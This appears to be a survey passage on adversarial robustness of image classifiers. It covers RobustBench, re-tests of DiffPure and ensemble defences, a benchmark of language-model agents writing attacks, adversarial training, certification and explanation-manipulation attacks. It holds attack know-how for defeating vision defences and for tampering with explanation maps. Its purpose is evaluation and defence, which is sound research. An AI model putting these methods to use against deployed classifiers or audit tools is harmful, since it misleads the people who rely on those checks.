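The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only networks on which that test is likely to be reliable. Croce and colleagues set three restrictions:

- The network must in general have non-zero gradients, because a defence that rounds its input disables three of AutoAttack's four parts.
- It must give the same output each time for the same picture. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also leaves unclear what counts as a correct prediction.
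- It must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

Designers also have to publish a paper about the defence and share the trained network with the organisers. The organisers can temporarily list a network without this, but they mark its result as unverified. Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions may bias the ranking, and say they will lift them if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences becomes available.

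AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network even when the network meets all three conditions. One such network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change its scores abruptly. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered this to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy found so far for each network.

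### Signs of a faulty evaluation

AutoAttack's warning is based on one of five signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Each sign is a result that could not occur if the attack were working properly.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step one | More steps should find at least as many errors |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
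| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the picture entirely |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradients miss | A working gradient attack should find them first |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every smaller perturbation is still allowed |

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) has an example of the third sign. It reports that one small network kept 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with an unlimited budget (255/255). The correct figure is 0%, so that attack's results at smaller budgets are not reliable either.

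Some defences mask their gradients without showing any of these five signs, so the absence of the signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a complete test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

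A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean pictures before classification. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, enough to mask the perturbation but not the content, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. The defence doesn't require retraining the classifier or assuming a particular type of attack.

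Attacking DiffPure requires computing a gradient through the whole cleaning process. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used a method that recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. They reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and an improvement of up to 5.44 points over adversarial training.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, retested the cleaning defence with exact gradients. Their attack saves only the picture and the noise at each step and recomputes the rest when needed. Because cleaning is random, they measured accuracy both with a single cleaning run and with predictions averaged over 50 runs.

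| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | One run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, unaltered pictures | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| DiffPure, earlier attack (DiffAttack) | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Variant with a discrete diffusion model, exact gradients | 40.20% | 35.29% |

Averaging helped the defence against the earlier attack but hurt it against exact gradients, probably because averaging removes both errors and correct answers that are due to chance. It brings back the correct class if the attack has not changed the typical prediction, but makes the wrong class more certain if it has. Du and colleagues point out that randomness can also mislead testers into overstating the attack's success, if they stop at the first cleaning run that gives a wrong answer.

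*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), an earlier re-test, also found lower figures, with DiffPure at 55.96% and a second diffusion defence, GDMP, at 40.97% instead of the reported 90.10%. Talluri describes a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which diffusion cleaning failed against attacks that used correct gradients, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs.

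DiffPure is therefore much weaker than its designers reported, but on Du's figures it is still quite useful, since an undefended network would score near zero. The loss of 25 to 28 points is several times the reported advantage over adversarial training. Some designers of later cleaning defences have repeated the old mistake. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an improved version that its designers tested only with the attack that had broken its predecessor.

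### The multi-resolution ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to need no adversarial training. It gives the network four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with added noise and small random shifts. It then collects predictions from several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, or 78% and 51% with some adversarial training. Perturbations computed against the network also looked like the target class, a trait researchers associated with robust networks.

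In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence from its public code and attacked it on 100 test images. The third to sixth rows each add one improvement to the attack.

| Attack, L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
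| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation. The perturbation still worked when CrossMax was restored, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The designers' original attack was too weak to reveal this. When the researchers re-testing the defence modified the network so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby, that attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

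The re-test also had an error. Its first version reported robust accuracy near zero, but the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the perturbation limit in each round relative to the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

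Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. This is higher than 13.6% but less than half the original 48%. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. Most of a lecture audience, given a short list of classes, called an altered picture of a house a road, as the network did. That demonstration used only two pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the network's errors people would share.

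### Can AI agents carry out the re-tests?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. Tramèr and one of those colleagues, Carlini, later helped build AutoAdvExBench, which measures how well language models can write such attacks. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that attacks the defence within the usual L∞ budget. The attack succeeds if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises.

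The best agent on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of the 24. The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, but only 13 of the exercises. General-purpose coding agents, without the step-by-step guidance Carlini and colleagues had built for the task, broke none.

On research code, the agents mostly failed before any attack began. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack and obtained a gradient for 22. Its one-step attack succeeded on 13 and its multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

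The score of 11 out of 51 is a poor guide to what current systems can do, because these models date from early 2025 or before and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Better programming ability should help agents run old, badly documented code. Gradient masking was a different kind of obstacle, and the agents never found a way around it when a defence's gradient gave no useful direction for an attack, whereas human experts had needed to do this to break many of the defences in the earlier re-tests.

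## How robust are the best classifiers, and what does robustness cost?

Adversarial training has held up better under re-testing than any other defence. It trains a network on images perturbed during training to fool that same network. The leading classifiers on RobustBench use it, and the best of them classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. These classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do.

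### Adversarial training, from one step to many

Szegedy's group had already mixed adversarial examples into the training images, but their penalty method was too slow for large experiments. With the one-step gradient sign method (FGSM), Goodfellow and colleagues could compute new examples at every stage of training. They minimised the average of two losses,

½ · L(x, y) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y),

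one for the unaltered digit and one for its perturbed version. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had little effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training even helped on unaltered digits, where the error rate of a large network fell from 1.14% to 0.78%.

A linear two-class classifier shows what this training does to the weights. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the worst L∞ perturbation lowers the margin y(w · x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training therefore minimises

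log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

In the worked example of a linear score, the margin was 0.7 and the absolute weights added up to 3.5. With ε = 0.1, adversarial training reduces the margin to 0.7 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, which raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.53. The penalty on each weight is proportional to its size, so training shrinks the weights that add little to the margin.

Goodfellow's group measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had trained against. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal in a form that covers every attack within the budget:

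minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget of 8/255.
2. Raise the loss with seven steps of PGD, each of 2/255.
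3. Compute how the loss at the perturbed images depends on the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations against the updated network.

The third step needs justification because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst. Under Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, since ReLU has a kink at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

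Training against FGSM alone fails at large budgets. The one-step attack produces a narrow set of perturbations, and a network can learn to handle those while remaining defenceless against PGD. Network size also matters. A small network that was accurate on MNIST after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Mądry's group explain that a decision boundary has to be more complicated to avoid a whole box around each image than to avoid the image alone.

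"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 45.8%. The adversarially trained network kept 86.0% accuracy when the attacker had no access to its weights and instead computed PGD perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy.

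### What has raised the scores since 2017?

Most of the improvement has come from scale. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with the standard method. It reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, much like the 2017 network. Adding a module that rescales the network's activations raised robust accuracy by 3 points, to 47.28%. Under 20-step PGD, a weaker test, the gain was 9.5 points, which overstates the module's benefit.

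Many later methods also change the loss. TRADES, a common one, uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and perturbed versions. The penalty's weight sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began to add artificial ones made by diffusion models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

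loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. B and E fall as the generated images become more like real ones.

According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good. The previous record holder had too many weights for its training set. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million weights and more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the record holder, with 267 million weights, reached 70.69%. Bartoldson's group then trained a larger network on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for each real one. It had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. This training is compute-intensive because computing ten PGD steps per image makes each round take nine times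 as much compute as an ordinary one.

Changes in both architecture and scale have improved robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to a vision transformer made a significant difference to robustness. One was to replace the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of about a billion web images. To reduce computation, most of the training used images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for 5.12 billion samples in all, with only two or three attack steps. Short training stages at 224 and 336 pixels followed. The largest network has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under L∞ attack, beating the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points.

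Model size may matter more for robustness than the amount of training data. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of black-box attacks by about 13.4% on average, compared with about 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on much larger datasets.

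### Current scores and the loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would be on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The last column of the table gives the average difference in accuracy, using only the robust networks for which there is a published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

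| Test | Most robust network: clean, robust | Ten most robust: average clean | Best ordinary network | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6%, 75.28% | 93.65% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51%, 87.28% | 93.80% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13%, 44.78% | 74.87% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80%, 62.12% | 77.94% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

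The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary network, which misclassifies 0.5%. The ten most robust ImageNet networks are on average 13 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Part of that difference is due to architecture, so the 8.5 points in the last column are a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) put this loss at about 10 points for ImageNet transformers trained with and without adversarial training.

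Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables, including one stating that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy. Bunzel also reports an average loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 that includes approximate matches between architectures. That average is unreliable because it compares the best robust CIFAR-100 network's accuracy with the 95.34% that an ordinary network achieved on the much easier CIFAR-10.

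In all four tests, a network modified with MeanSparse ranks first. MeanSparse is a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a network's activations after training. On CIFAR-10, the modified network's robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than that of Bartoldson's network, which has the same architecture.

The large transformer of Wang, Li and colleagues has the highest ImageNet score. It beats the top network in Bunzel's table by about nine points in robust accuracy and five in clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is slightly above the median of 82.6% for the ordinary ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison. As of July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the ranking is of little use for judging progress since then.

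### How well do people do on the attacked images?

The curves fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong. The three people did about 25% worse on these images than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 took the same test and would score 85.31% under the same assumption.

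The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, mostly because nobody could confidently recognise the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

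The definition of an adversarial example assumes that a change within the usual budget of 8/255 leaves the true class alone, but such a change apparently altered the true class of about 7% of these small pictures. The distances that Risse's group measured between classes do not contradict this, because they were distances between existing photographs, and a picture can come to look like a horse without being near any particular photograph of one.

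The 90.46% figure estimates how accurately people classify images perturbed to fool a network. It doesn't measure how robust people are, because an attack aimed at human vision might do more damage. The estimate also rests on only three people, all of whom worked on the study, and assumes they would have made no mistakes on the images the network got right. It may match the plateau of the curves partly by luck, since the curves extend far beyond any network the team trained. The team calculated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so most of any further gain would have to come from better training methods.

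### Is the loss of clean accuracy necessary?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that for some data no training method can avoid the loss. An artificial dataset with two kinds of measurement illustrates the argument:

- One strong measurement equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest.
- Each of n weak measurements averages η times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√n.

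A classifier that adds up the weak measurements is right 99.9% of the time. But an L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, which is only 0.06 for n = 10,000, can flip the sign of every weak measurement's average. The attacker can hardly change the strong measurement, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. Suppose one has at least 99% clean accuracy. The strong measurement is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those. So when the weak measurements disagree with the strong one, the classifier must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, where following the weak measurements gives the wrong answer. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

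The argument is sound for data of this kind, but photographs may not be like that. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas's group, a network learned from perturbations alone. This suggests that photographs contain useful measurements an attacker can reverse, but it doesn't show that a classifier needs them to be accurate. People recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 pictures, apparently without relying on these measurements.

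Replies to Tsipras's group have questioned how researchers measure robustness and train networks for it. Bunzel cites Pang and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a better definition could reconcile robustness with accuracy. The usual definition requires a network to give the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the picture has begun to look like something else. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues split robust error into the images that a network misclassifies without an attack and those that it misclassifies only under attack. For the best CIFAR-10 network, these are 6.4% and 18.3% of the test images, so most of its robust error would remain even if it recovered all its lost clean accuracy.

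Experiments also show that the loss of clean accuracy depends on the budget and the network. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training on ImageNet with a budget of only 0.5/255 raised clean accuracy for transformers and lowered it for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy has risen from 87.3% to 93.6% since 2017, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 75.28%. Part of the early loss therefore came from small networks and too few images. Nobody has yet eliminated the loss at the usual budgets, and the theory doesn't establish how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

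### Certified robustness

Any of these robust accuracies could fall if someone finds a stronger attack. A certified radius avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no perturbation up to that size changes the prediction. RobustBench mostly lists networks without such proofs. Two methods dominate research on such proofs for large networks, and both usually measure perturbations by their L2 size.

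Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If the top class has a probability p above one half under this noise, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *RRISE* (2026) gives this formula and traces it to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

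If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a fraction p = 0.9 of the noisy copies fall in the top class, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud separates the 90% of copies in the top class from the rest, so the attacker has to move the centre by 0.64 before the top class loses its majority.

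A radius of 0.64 exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but it guarantees little against L∞ attacks on large pictures. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so if all of them change equally, each can move by only 0.64/388, or about 0.4 of a grey level. Image files store whole levels, so even the smallest change to every value exceeds the guarantee. The guarantee still covers a one-level change to any 26,000 of the values.

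Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from the votes and uses a lower bound. At σ = 0.5, if 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are assigned to the top class, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.867, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is at most about 1.9. Covering every perturbation within the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet would take an L2 radius of 6.09. More noise would raise this maximum radius but also make the pictures harder to classify.

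*Position* (2025) gives a second form of the formula for when the runner-up class has a probability of at most q. The radius is then (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.05 in the example, the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.73. The paper argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

The voting takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE*, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates it so that its radii are valid with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification.

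The other method limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class score f never changes by more than K times the L2 size of a perturbation, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the prediction. K is called a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. This bound can be very loose. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never enlarges a perturbation that much.

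*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks in which no layer can enlarge a difference. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The researchers proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign, so they replaced convolutions with shifts. The table compares their networks with BRONet, the leading network of this kind from 2025. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

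| Images | L2 radius | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, certified | LipNeXt, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | no figure | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Unlike the guarantees from smoothing, which hold with high probability, these are absolute, and they need only one pass through the network. But they come with a large loss of accuracy on ImageNet, where the network certified at a radius of 1 misclassifies 59% of unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy that can be proved for it and its accuracy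 under the attacks tried so far.

Larger networks have helped here as well. The CIFAR-10 results come from a network with 512 million weights, trained with generated images, and the ImageNet results come from one with 2 billion weights. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues beat the earlier best of 14.2% by eight points. At a radius of 0.14 they beat BRONet by only half a point, although BRONet was trained with generated images.

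### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

Adversarial training covers only the types of perturbation used in training, and tests by Scionis's group showed that an L∞-trained network can lose most of its robust accuracy under L1 attack. Better networks seem to lose less. Singh and colleagues found that their changes to architecture and training improved robustness to other types of perturbation even more than to the L∞ perturbations used in training. The large ImageNet transformer of Wang, Li and colleagues keeps 70.4% accuracy under L2 attack and 46.7% under L1 attack, both records at publication.

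In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) computed an ordinary FGSM perturbation and slightly transformed it before adding it to the picture. Networks that had withstood AutoAttack and plain FGSM were vulnerable to this simple variant. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond the threat model they assume. That would be right if the transformed perturbations exceed the original budget. If they stay within it, the result is more serious, because AutoAttack should have found them.

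*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that further training on adversarial examples helped ResNet-50 networks handle changes in structure but not changes in colour.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks divide pictures into classes more as people do. They paired four robust ImageNet networks in every way and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks in a pair confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures.

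Each network agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The average for the four networks had to be close to 50%, because one network in each pair matches a person's choice whenever the other doesn't, so the informative result is that none of the four came out ahead. A network that responded to the pictures as people do would have won nearly all its contests. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, such a network agreed with people about 86% to 88% of the time.

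Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants. Because the study included no ordinary networks, it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does, since people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models of many kinds and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness under AutoAttack and similarity to human vision.

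## How does attacking the explanation reverse the usual goal?

An ordinary attack changes the predicted class, while an explanation-manipulation attack keeps the class and changes the explanation map, which shows how important each pixel was to the prediction. People use these maps to check whether a network relied on the object in a picture or on something irrelevant, such as the background. If a small perturbation can change the map without changing the class, that check is unreliable even for a network whose predictions withstand attack.

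### How software computes an explanation map

The simplest map is the input gradient of the predicted class's score. Write h(x) for the map of an image x and y for the predicted class. The importance of the i-th pixel value is then

hᵢ(x) = |∂s_y(x)/∂xᵢ|,

which measures how strongly a tiny change to that value would move the score. FGSM keeps the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, whereas the gradient map keeps the size and discards the sign. In the worked example of a linear score, the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, so the map is (2, 1, 0.5) for every image and no perturbation can alter it. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, and so does its map.

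The gradient map can miss a pixel that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score of an image with two pixel values is min(2x₁, 1) + 0.5x₂. At x = (0.8, 0.6), the first term has reached its ceiling of 1, so small changes to x₁ don't change the score and the map is (0, 0.5). Yet the first pixel contributed 1.0 of the 1.3 total.

Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image b, often a black one, to x:

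hᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s_y/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt.

In the example, the first pixel's gradient is 2 for the first 62.5% of the line and 0 after that. Its average is 1.25, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.0. The second pixel gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The two values add up to 1.3, the difference in score between the image and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen gradients, which makes this map slower to compute than the plain gradient.

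Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It gives the predicted class a relevance of 1 and the other classes 0, then divides each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use a rule that counts only positive weights. Unit i receives the fraction

aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺

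of the relevance of unit j above it, where a is a unit's activation and w⁺ is the connecting weight, or 0 if that weight is negative. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.8 receives activations of 3, 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The positive contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, so the three units below receive 0.6, 0.2 and nothing. Repeating this down to the pixels gives the map, with a slightly different rule in the first layer because pixel values have fixed limits.

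### Three attacks in one notation

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey, describes attacks on predictions and on explanations in the same terms, and the table follows that approach. D measures how different two maps are, t is a wrong class the attacker chooses, and λ sets how much the map matters relative to the class.

| Attack | Class | Map | The attacker's problem |
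|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction attack | Changes | Unrestricted | Maximise L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |
| Explanation-manipulation attack | Stays | Changes | Maximise D(h(x), h(x + δ)) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = f(x) |
| Attack on both | Changes to t | Stays | Minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂² with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |

All three rows use the same kind of perturbation budget. A changed class means the attack succeeded in the first row but failed in the second, where the attacker must leave the class unchanged. A network could therefore keep all of its accuracy under an explanation-manipulation attack while every one of its explanation maps changed, and a test of robust accuracy would not detect the change.

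The third attack targets people who check the explanation map for signs of tampering. An ordinary prediction attack doesn't constrain the map, which often changes visibly along with the predicted class. An attacker who also keeps the map from changing removes that warning.

### A smooth substitute for ReLU

PGD's step-by-step method suits all three problems, but the second and third need a gradient of the map itself. For a gradient map, this is a second derivative of the score, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The gradient is constant within each linear piece of the network, so a tiny step there doesn't change the map, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

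A score computed from two pixel values shows the difficulty. Let s(x) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals the larger of the two values. At (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient map is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the importance. At (0.50, 0.51), the score is still 0.51, but the map is (0, 1). Changing each value by 0.01 reverses the map and leaves the score the same. But the gradient of the map at the first point is zero, so an attacker can't use it to find this change.

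Dombrowski and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU, while they compute the perturbation, with the softplus function

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)).

Softplus looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, which gets sharper as β grows. With β = 10, the map at the first point becomes (0.525, 0.475) and shifts gradually as the pixel values change, so the attack has a gradient to follow. In most of their experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which brought the substitute closer to the real network. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. Attackers use a similar substitution against defences that round their input.

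### Moving the important pixels

The first attack of this kind came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, which means that the attack has to change the relative importance of pixels and can't succeed by making every score larger or smaller. Their three versions differ in the quantity they maximise:

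- The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the k pixels that originally scored highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible from where it was.
- The targeted attack raises the total importance of a region that the attacker has chosen.

If half of a map's importance is at column 40 and half is at column 60, its centre is at column 50. Moving a fifth of the total importance from column 40 to column 140 shifts the centre to column 70.

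Each version takes 300 steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.5 grey levels in the direction that increases the chosen quantity, then clips the total change to the budget, which is at most 8 levels in the examples below. Nothing in these steps keeps the predicted class the same, so at the end the attack discards any of the 300 images that the network assigns to a different class. It returns the remaining image with the largest change in the map.

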